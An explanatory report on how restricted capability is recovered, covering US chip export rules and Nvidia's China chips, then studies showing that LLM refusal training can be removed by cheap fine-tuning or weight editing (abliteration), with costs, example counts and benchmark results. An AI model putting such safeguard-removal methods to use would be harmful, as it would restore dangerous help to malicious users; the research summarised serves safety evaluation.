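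Finally, DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, and the numbers take up half as much memory. But eight bits can express at most 256 values. If one number in a table is unusually large, the scale has to stretch to include it, and small numbers become hard to tell apart. The engineers therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. They also found that the H800 kept running totals too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so they moved the totals to more precise registers after every 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts in 8-bit form, which halved the outgoing traffic.

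### Which methods answered the slower link

| Method | Main benefit | Tied to the H800's slower NVLink? |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | avoids exchanges inside each layer | yes, directly |
| Eight network cards per server | more capacity between servers | partly |
| DualPipe | hides traffic behind calculation | partly, as it mostly hides traffic between servers |
| At most four servers per token | fewer crossings between servers | partly, as it relies on NVLink being faster than the network |
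| 8-bit numbers | faster arithmetic, less memory | no, though they also reduce traffic |
| Experts | less arithmetic per token | no, and they add traffic |

DualPipe and the routing limit would also be useful on H100s, because traffic between servers goes through the network cards. A cluster of H100s with the same cards would have the same bottleneck.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that the network between servers limited this traffic more than NVLink did, even after Nvidia slowed NVLink. In the time a token takes to reach a server over the network, NVLink can pass it on to 160 ÷ 50 = 3.2 experts. A token with eight experts in four servers needs only two per server on average, so NVLink had capacity to spare.

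### The chip-hours and whether they are credible

DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million chip-hours to pretrain V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 hours, and later training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.576 million. This figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it understates the cost of developing the model. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models in 2024.

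The hours are consistent with the training speed in the later paper. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens per day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes just over 54 days, or about 2.67 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips. But this check cannot show which chips DeepSeek used, because an H100 has the same arithmetic speed as an H800.

H100s were never legally available in China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any it had. Allen still thinks its training methods are strong evidence that it used H800s. He cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of these methods are ideal for chips with slow links. The best evidence is probably that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, because DualPipe would make sense on either chip. Allen concludes that H800s alone could train a model like V3, but he doesn't conclude that DeepSeek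 had no other chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, claimed that DeepSeek and its parent company had 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s.

### Where slow communication still costs time

The engineers could hide communication during training because the chips had enough calculation to do in the meantime. Generating text is harder, as Zhao and colleagues show with a calculation of their own. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts, the eight that the router picked and the one that all tokens share. Its roughly 7,000 numbers take up 1 byte each on the way out and 2 bytes each on the way back. Over a 400-gigabit card, the exchange takes

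(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 120.96 microseconds.

Over a link with 900 GB/s in each direction, it takes

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 900 GB/s = 6.72 microseconds.

To keep the chips busy, the system alternates between two groups of tokens, so each layer needs two such exchanges. With 61 layers, the time per token on the slower network is 2 × 61 × 120.96 microseconds, or 14.76 milliseconds. A user can therefore receive at most 67 tokens per second. The faster link would raise that limit to about 1,200.

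Both ceilings are theoretical. They assume that calculation never takes longer than communication. Zhao and colleagues note that it usually does with long texts, in which case a faster link would help less than the 18-fold difference suggests.

The 900 GB/s link in the calculation belongs to the GB200 NVL72, a later Nvidia system that joins 72 chips, so the calculation does not compare an H800 with an H100. The H100's NVLink is also rated at 900 GB/s, but that figure counts both directions, so it has only 450 GB/s each way. If all the experts could fit in one server, the same exchange would take about 30 microseconds over the H800's NVLink and 13 over the H100's. Between servers, H100s with 400-gigabit network cards would take the same 121 microseconds as H800s.

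So the remaining drawback was mainly that large models answered more slowly, and much of that delay came from the network rather than from the export version of the chip. The delay matters most for models that use a lot of inference-time compute. It can also slow reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many sample answers and learns from their scores.

### How much capability the buyers regained

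Early estimates of the slowdown were rough. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, considered the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips, according to ETCentric. AleksandarK's *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* repeats a Chinese report that the chip reached about 70 percent of the A100's performance, but does not name the task. The article then cuts the A100's arithmetic speeds by 30 percent, which cannot be right because Nvidia slowed only the links.

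In May 2023, before Nvidia had shipped the H800 in large numbers, The Financial Express reported that industry experts expected some AI tasks to take 10 to 30 percent longer on it than on Nvidia's fastest chips, and some costs to double. In the same article, Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. Tencent was presumably comparing them with its older equipment, so the estimate shows that the H800 was useful but not how far it fell short of an H100.

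DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the slower links reduced training speed. If DualPipe hid nearly all the communication, as DeepSeek says it did, the main loss was the 20 processing units on each chip that managed the communication. With those units back, a chip would have 132 units for arithmetic instead of 112, which would make it at most 18 percent faster. A faster NVLink would recover only part of this, because some units would still have to handle the traffic between servers. The estimate leaves out any gain from a better layout or a better model that faster links might have allowed. DeepSeek has not published the same run on H100s.

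Making up for the slower links mostly took skilled work. DeepSeek's engineers built their training software from scratch and wrote parts of the communication code in PTX, a language close to the chip's own instructions. Allen traces some of this skill to DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, a trading firm that had long worked on getting more out of its own computers. Many other buyers of H800s would have struggled to do the same. But DeepSeek later released its communication library, DeepEP, and its code for 8-bit multiplication, DeepGEMM, so other companies can now download much of what its engineers had to invent, just as miners could download NiceHash's program.

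One efficient model does not show that the export controls failed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes their goal as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips. A cluster of 2,048 chips is small by that standard. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. American developers can also use 8-bit arithmetic and mixture-of-experts models, with more and faster chips. Allen judges that DeepSeek's January 2025 models were level with the best American models of the previous summer, and he rejects the conclusion that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips.

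The handicap would also have grown if the limit had stayed in place. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the gap would "grow quickly over time" as training requirements increased, according to the Taipei Times (2023). A link speed of 400 GB/s is 67 percent of the A100's, 44 percent of the H100's, and 22 percent of the B200's 1,800 GB/s.

These arguments support export controls in general more than they support the 600 GB/s limit. The limit did not restrict how many A800s and H800s a company could buy, and Nvidia's sales to China in the year to October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, according to Allen. That total includes other products, but he believes the number of A800s and H800s was enormous. In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing", although their case also rested on China's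 progress in making its own chips. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem with the two chips by December 2022. Sales of both chips remained legal until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link condition.

Until then, a company that could manage the traffic could simply buy more chips to make up for the remaining slowdown. If H100s would have been 18 percent faster, a cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed about 370 more chips to match the same number of H100s. Even at the top of the range experts gave in 2023, it would have needed only about 610 more.

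## Chips and clusters that are strong where the rule does not measure

In October 2023 the bureau widened the chip rule by dropping the link condition, so that arithmetic performance alone put the A800 and H800 over the limit. In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that some chips outside the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It wrote in one reply to a commenter that it was keeping the link condition, but the revised definition of a restricted chip has no such condition, and the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) lists the condition's removal.

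If the rule had limited only arithmetic, a maker could also have sold chips just below the limit, and buyers could have made up the difference by, in the bureau's words, "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which its press release describes as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

### How the thresholds combine

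The bureau could have lowered the TPP limit instead. CSET thinks that officials wanted to bring it down from 4,800 to 1,600, but that this would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards. Newer chips perform more operations per square millimetre, so a density limit can catch a modern chip and spare an old one with the same TPP. For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures combine like this:

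| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1,600 | free | free | free | free |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | free | free | notice | licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | free | notice | notice | licence |
| 4,800 or more | licence | licence | licence | licence |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are unrestricted below a TPP of 4,800 and need only a notice above it. The exporter gives this notice to the bureau before shipping, and the government has 25 days to let the sale proceed or demand a licence.

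Suppose a maker wants to sell a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000. A modern die of 300 square millimetres gives the chip a performance density of 6.7, so it needs a licence. A die of 700 square millimetres lowers the density to 2.9, and the chip no longer needs one. The maker must use more than twice as much silicon for the same TPP. Buyers can still combine many weak chips, but each one costs more to produce.

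A chipmaker cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap, older silicon, because only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. The whole of such a die counts, including its caches (small stores of data next to the arithmetic units). Memory stacks beside the die do not count, according to CSET, so the chipmaker can add as much of this memory as will fit without changing the TPP or the density.

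The table's top row leaves a gap as well. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,580 and would be unrestricted whatever its performance density. The bureau adds up the TPP of all the chips on one circuit board, so the maker would have to sell the pieces on separate boards, and the buyer would have to reconnect them.

### The H20 against the thresholds

On 9 November 2023, 23 days after the bureau released the rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. The H20, the most important of them for large language models, uses the H100's large die with most of its arithmetic capacity turned off.

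IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, quotes the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Both give the same TPP:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368.

The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so the H20's performance density is

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91.

The H20 is 1.3 percent below the TPP line of 2,400 and 9 percent below the density line of 3.2. Crossing either line would have made it subject to the notice procedure. Its exact area matters little, since any die larger than 740 square millimetres would keep the density below 3.2. For a die of this size, the TPP line is the tighter limit. The density line alone would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600. But a chip with a TPP above 2,400 is in the free zone only if its density is below 1.6, which would have required more than 1,500 square millimetres of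 logic.

Nvidia could have offered nearly twice the arithmetic performance on the same die if it had been willing to notify the government and wait for an answer, but it chose the performance range that required no permission. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the H20 line as one that Nvidia "explicitly designed to comply" with the earlier restrictions.

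| | H100 | H20 | Limited by the October 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | yes, through TPP and density |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | no |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | no |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | no longer |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. It also has the H100's full link speed, more than twice the H800's, because the bureau had just stopped measuring link speed.

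### The claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster

Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the H20 was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. They published the figure before mass production began, so it cannot be based on the chip's use in large data centres. IFP repeated it in 2025, citing their article. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, specifies that the H20 generates up to 20 percent more tokens per second "at low batch sizes", when a chip serves few conversations at once.

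Memory bandwidth alone explains most of this advantage, since the H20 reads a model's weights 1.19 times as fast as the H100 (4.0 ÷ 3.35). For a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, reading all the weights once takes 4.0 milliseconds on the H20 and 4.8 on the H100.

With more conversations at once, reading the weights takes no longer, but the arithmetic grows until it takes more time than the reading. If the chip can read and calculate at the same time, the most it can generate for this model is:

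| Conversations at once | H20 (tokens per second, all conversations) | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 209 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 6,700 |
| 64 | 9,250 | 13,400 |
| 256 | 9,250 | 53,600 |

The H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at 37 simultaneous conversations. The H100 overtakes it at about 45 and is almost six times as fast at 256. The H20 is also much slower at processing prompts, because arithmetic speed limits that step. Processing a 10,000-token prompt with this model takes at least 1.1 seconds on an H20 and 0.16 seconds on an H100.

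These figures leave out the earlier results stored for each conversation. With long texts, reading these stored results can take most of the time, and the H20 then keeps its lead even when handling more conversations at once. Its larger memory also helps. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes for conversations on an H100 and 26 on an H20. At Patel and Singh's figure of 43 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, the H100 has room for about 30,000 tokens and the H20 for about 77,000.

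Better software can also shrink the H20's advantage. DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the key-value cache by more than 90 percent. Somala notes that this makes arithmetic the bottleneck again for short and medium-length texts, which favours the H100. Memory remains the bottleneck for very long texts.

A buyer can avoid some of the H20's weaknesses by dividing the work between different chips. DeepSeek already runs prompt processing and text generation on separate groups of chips. A company that had stocked up on H800s could use those for prompt processing and H20s for text generation.

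### Why text generation gained value

The bureau had mainly training in mind when it set the thresholds. They appear under a heading about a revision to ensure that chips "for AI training are controlled", although the rule's introduction also mentions China's "development and deployment" of AI models. The H20 was heavily cut down for training. A company would need about 13,700 H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3. If the restricted capability was training alone, the H20 looked in 2023 much like a good-faith redesign.

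Two things weakened that description, and one was the number of chips available. According to an estimate that Somala cites, Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, and most of them probably went to China. A cluster of 13,700 would have taken less than 2 percent of that year's production. The density limit had made each unit of arithmetic expensive, but neither the old rule nor the new one capped the number of chips.

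The other was a change in how developers improve their models. In September 2024, eleven months after the rule, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model may generate thousands of tokens for one question. AI agents generate text for as long as they work on a task, and each web page or program output they read makes their conversation longer. Fast memory helps most with long texts like these.

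Text generation also became part of training, through reinforcement learning. Generating a model's sample answers takes the same work from a chip as serving users. Developers also use strong models to generate examples for training other models. A company can generate this text on H20s and adjust the weights on chips with faster arithmetic.

The shift toward running models had begun before the rule took effect. Huang estimated in February 2024 that running models accounted for 40 percent of Nvidia chip use, up from 10 percent six or seven years earlier. IFP also cites a forecast that by 2026 running models would take 4.5 times as much computation as training them.

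The H20 combines two cases that call for different remedies. Nvidia designed it around the thresholds, and what the thresholds left out then became more valuable as the technology changed. Officials could not easily have foreseen o1, but the importance of memory for text generation was already known in October 2023, since Patel and colleagues pointed out the H20's advantage within weeks.

However, the H20's advantage was over an older chip. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, reads its memory twice as fast as the H20. Chinese buyers of the H20 could run models well, but American companies soon had chips that were better in every respect.

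### The H20's licences

In April 2025 IFP urged the government to stop H20 shipments under an existing rule. The rule bars exporters from sending many kinds of chips to China, including ones as slow as the H20, if they know the buyer will use them in a "supercomputer". The definition covers any system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and IFP calculated that they would fit in roughly 15,300 cubic feet.

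ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered H20s worth at least $16 billion, or about 1.3 million chips. To stay within the rule, the three companies would have had to divide them among nearly 500 separate clusters. IFP considered this implausible, because companies normally prefer large clusters. It also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule when it trained its Hunyuan-Large model. Training that model on a cluster below the limit would have taken four to nine months. The evidence was indirect, since Tencent's published code mentions H20s only in the instructions for fine-tuning.

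On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, as quoted by TipRanks, the reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government was now measuring bandwidth, which the October 2023 rule had left out, but only through an instruction to one company. The limit was set at the H20's own figures, so a chip with slightly slower memory and links would still have fallen outside the requirement.

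NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. In July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025). China's government then refused to let the chip in. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

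IFP proposed two lasting remedies. The bureau could limit memory bandwidth as well as TPP and density, or restrict data-centre chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. The bureau had restricted HBM sold on its own since December 2024, but not HBM attached to a processor that stayed within the arithmetic limits.

This difference created another restoration route, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. They allege that suppliers packaged HBM with a cheap logic chip and shipped it to China as a finished processor, which the rules allowed. Chinese companies could then melt the solder and remove the memory for their own AI chips. Patel et al. suspect that the suppliers chose weak solder to make this easy, and they cite circumstantial evidence, a sudden rise in one distributor's revenue after the restriction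 began. If they are right, the package fits the pattern better than the H20 does, because the restricted part was inside it all along and restoration cost little more than the desoldering.

### Many weaker chips as one system

A country that cannot buy the best chips can also connect more of the chips it has. The American thresholds do little to prevent this, because they apply to a single chip or board. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, for example, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei built it as a substitute for Nvidia systems that Chinese companies could not buy, not to pass the American test, and each of its chips has a TPP of about 12,500, far above the limit.

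The usual difficulty with such a system is the slower traffic between servers, which DeepSeek's engineers had to design their model around. Huawei largely removed the difference in speed. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe how:

1. Each of the 48 servers holds eight Ascend chips and seven switch chips, which pass data between them.
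2. Each switch chip has 16 lines out of the server, leading to 16 larger switches in separate racks.
3. Each of these 112 outer switches has 48 ports, one for every server, so data can get from any server to any other through a single outer switch.
4. The lines leaving a server can together carry as much data as the network inside it, so traffic does not queue at the exit.

As a result, data moves less than 3 percent more slowly between chips in different servers than between chips in the same one, and the added delay is under a millionth of a second. Software can treat all 384 chips as one large machine. To run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same structure as V3, the engineers spread each layer's experts over 320 dies, one expert per die (each Ascend chip contains two dies). The dies work on the experts at the same time, and the network is fast enough to carry the extra traffic.

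In Huawei's test, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second while every user waited less than 50 milliseconds for the next token. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850. The comparison is rough because Huawei ran a benchmark with texts of a fixed length, while DeepSeek's figure comes from its deployed service. Most of the paper's authors also work for Huawei. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip.

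Huawei's CloudMatrix384 competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips. Each Ascend chip has about a third of the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip, but Huawei uses more than five times as many. According to Patel and colleagues, the whole system has almost double the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

The main drawbacks of Huawei's system are the electricity and parts it needs. Patel and colleagues put its power use at 4.1 times that of Nvidia's system. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, in Tom's Hardware, lists 559 kilowatts against 145, or 3.9 times. Each operation takes about two and a half times as much energy as on Nvidia's system. The network also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a similar design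 with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

Patel and colleagues argue that China can supply the electricity for Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, since in about a decade it added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. Chips are the tighter limit. Even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations expects it to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable ones. On those assumptions, Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027.

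Many of the Ascend chips also depended on breaches of other controls. According to Patel and colleagues, every 910B and 910C that the US government and outside analysts obtained contained dies that Huawei had bought through another company from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. Dense networking can turn hundreds of weak chips into one strong system, but it still requires a supply of those chips, so it restores the capability of a single large machine much more easily than that of a whole country's data centres.

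### The disputed Groq-based chip

In 2026 several news reports described another Nvidia chip for China that would be strong at running models. Late in 2025 Nvidia had licensed technology from Groq, a startup whose language processing unit (LPU) works alongside graphics chips to speed up a chatbot's answers. In March 2026 two sources told Reuters that Nvidia was preparing a version of the LPU that it could sell in China. According to The Standard, one of the sources said that Nvidia could adapt the chip to work with other systems, and that it was not downgraded or made specifically for China.

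In August, The Information reported, citing two Nvidia employees, that Nvidia would start shipping small batches of an LPU for Chinese customers by the end of the year and that several customers had ordered it. The chip reportedly complied with the export rules. In Nvidia's own products, the LPU works with Vera Rubin chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China, so the company had reportedly changed the software to let the LPU work with processors available there.

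Nvidia called the August report "incorrect". A spokesperson said the company had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026). The denial contradicts The Information's account of a chip tailored to Chinese customers. It is easier to reconcile with the March report, which described the chip as an ordinary LPU that Nvidia could connect to other processors. Selling such a chip in China would not require a China-specific product, and the chip's usefulness there would depend on which processors the buyer connected to it.

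## Safety training that later fine-tuning removes

Refusal training suppresses a language model's dangerous knowledge much as Nvidia's mining limiter suppressed a graphics card's speed. The test measures the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that the model declines, and the restricted capability is giving useful help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Anyone who has the model's weights can often restore that capability with a little more training.

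### Willingness and ability

A model that knows no chemistry and one that knows as much as a professor can both have a 100% refusal rate on questions about nerve agents. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center (2026), Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's capability, which sets the upper limit on the help it could give a terrorist, from its disposition, which determines how much of that help it actually gives.

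Evaluators who want to measure a model's ability therefore have to prevent refusals. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American closed models. They disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark, which left the model's ability unknown.

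A refusal rate is not a very stable measure of a model's willingness to help either. Hadley's organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from openly harmful to research. In 15 percent of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. A test that searches only for phrases such as "I cannot" could count those responses as refusals.

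### Why a little training is enough

Refusal training changes much less in a model than pretraining does. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which one common form of safety training taught a model to bypass its ability to write toxic text without removing that ability. It also cites a study that found that only about 3 percent of a model's weights were critical to safety.

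Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) note in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* that researchers have also called current safety training "shallow", because it acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. Each token depends on those before it, so a response that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, while one that begins to answer continues with what the model learned in pretraining. Further training then only has to change how the response begins, and doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry.

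Removing a model's refusals cannot give it knowledge it never had. In one experiment that Young cites, editing a model's weights raised the model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent, but raised its score on a set of security tasks only from 46 to 50 percent.

### The first demonstrations in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed how little fine-tuning it took to compromise a model's safety training. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Ten harmful examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

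Later that month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported undoing the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for under $200. They needed a single graphics card, and the model afterwards refused only about 1 percent of requests, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists this result along with several similar ones.

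Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A company that trains a model further on its own customer-service records may therefore make it less safe without intending to or noticing. If the company tested the model's refusals only before this training, the result no longer applies.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and ability separately and then combined them. Ideally, they would have asked models realistic questions about building weapons and had experts check the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they used two substitutes:

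1. Accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The evaluators also read off which of the four answer letters the model considers most probable, which gives an answer even when the model would have refused.
2. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model helps with, as judged by another language model. Nobody checks whether the help is correct.

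The estimate of what a malicious user could get from the model is the product of the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The largest model Dombrowski and colleagues tested was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. As released, it answered 85 percent of the biology questions correctly and complied with 3 percent of the dangerous biology requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. They then fine-tuned it on 51 harmful examples. Its accuracy stayed at 85 percent, but its compliance rose to 80 percent, which raised its effective dangerous capability to 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. They call the difference between the two scores, 0.65, the safety gap. All the work fitted on one server with eight H100 chips.

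| Llama 3 model (billions of weights) | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Effective dangerous capability, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |

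Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. The 70-billion-parameter model breaks the trend because it already complied with 18 percent of requests before anyone tampered with it, but capability after fine-tuning rises with each increase in size. A regulator who tested only the released models would see almost no difference between the smallest and the largest, although the largest offers twice as much capability to someone who removes its refusals.

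In the other family they tested, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the gap grew partly for a different reason. The version with 1.5 billion weights had few refusals to remove, because it already complied with 75 percent of the biology requests as released. Fine-tuning raised its compliance to 79 percent, and raised the 72-billion version's from 21 to 92 percent.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a rough estimate. A model may do worse on real weapons questions than on harmless ones, and the product would then overstate the danger. A model that knew nothing and never refused would still score 0.25 by guessing on four-choice questions. Comparing a model's scores before and after tampering is more informative than a single score.

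The same experiments confirmed the accidental effect on newer models. After the 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0 to 86 percent. The deliberately harmful training raised it to only 73 percent.

Fine-tuning usually lowered the rated quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by only 5 points for the 405-billion-parameter model. Abliteration, which edits the weights directly and needs no further training, left the quality almost unchanged, but it can shift behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave edited and unedited models a decision task that the originals had never refused. The edited models made more optimistic decisions. In one model family they also expressed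 more confidence, and in the other they expressed less.

### TamperBench

An attempt to remove refusals may fail only because the tester chose poor settings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tried many settings in *TAMPERBENCH*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Two kinds were fine-tuning on harmless data, six were fine-tuning on harmful data in different forms, and one changed the model's internal activations while it ran. An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and kind of tampering, or 7,560 trials in all.

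The search kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this condition, the search would have favored models that were broken. One Qwen model, pushed to be as harmful as possible, agreed to everything, but its score on the knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 percent, so it would have been little use to a criminal.

Hossain and colleagues scored models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The six harmful kinds of fine-tuning had similar effects, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84.

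They found no dependable sign of which models would resist:

- Size did not help. In smaller trials with a 32-billion Qwen and a 70-billion Llama, harmful fine-tuning produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion versions.
- The training that turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant had opposite effects in two families. The 4-billion Qwen3 assistant averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, and the raw model 0.84. Among the Llama models, the assistants scored higher than the raw models.
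- Five of the models had extra defences meant to resist tampering, and these gave little protection unless they also damaged the model's general ability.

The Llama result seems to come from a difference in ability. After tampering, the raw and assistant versions refused about equally often, but the assistant versions wrote better answers. Making a model more helpful may therefore also make it more dangerous once its refusals are removed.

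### Newer and larger models

In 2026 Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for the security company Cracken AI, edited 24 open-weight models, from one with 0.6 billion weights to Kimi K2, which has a trillion. They wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. On their own test, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100 to 7 percent, while it still refused all requests for explicit content and 75 percent of those about violence. On prompts from public benchmarks, its refusals of cybercrime requests fell less, from 88 to 51 percent.

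The company has an interest in showing that the method works, and it counted refusals by searching for set phrases. In Young's tests on other models, such counts differed from an automatic judge's by about 7 percentage points per model, which is too little to explain a drop from 100 to 7. The gap between the two test sets is a better reason for caution, because the edit may have worked best on requests like those the company used to develop it.

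The 24 models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed; the largest drop was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The edit failed entirely on some models, including Mistral-Large and GLM-4.7. As in TamperBench, model size didn't predict the outcome. The type of safety training and the model's architecture predicted it best.

The whole experiment took about 600 chip-hours, which would cost $1,200 at the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting its H800s. Hadetskyi and colleagues used newer chips that probably cost more, but even at five times the price, the total for 24 models would be $6,000. DeepSeek used more than 4,000 times as many chip-hours to train V3. The cost estimate leaves out the engineers' time, and their first attempts made Kimi K2 refuse less often on every topic.

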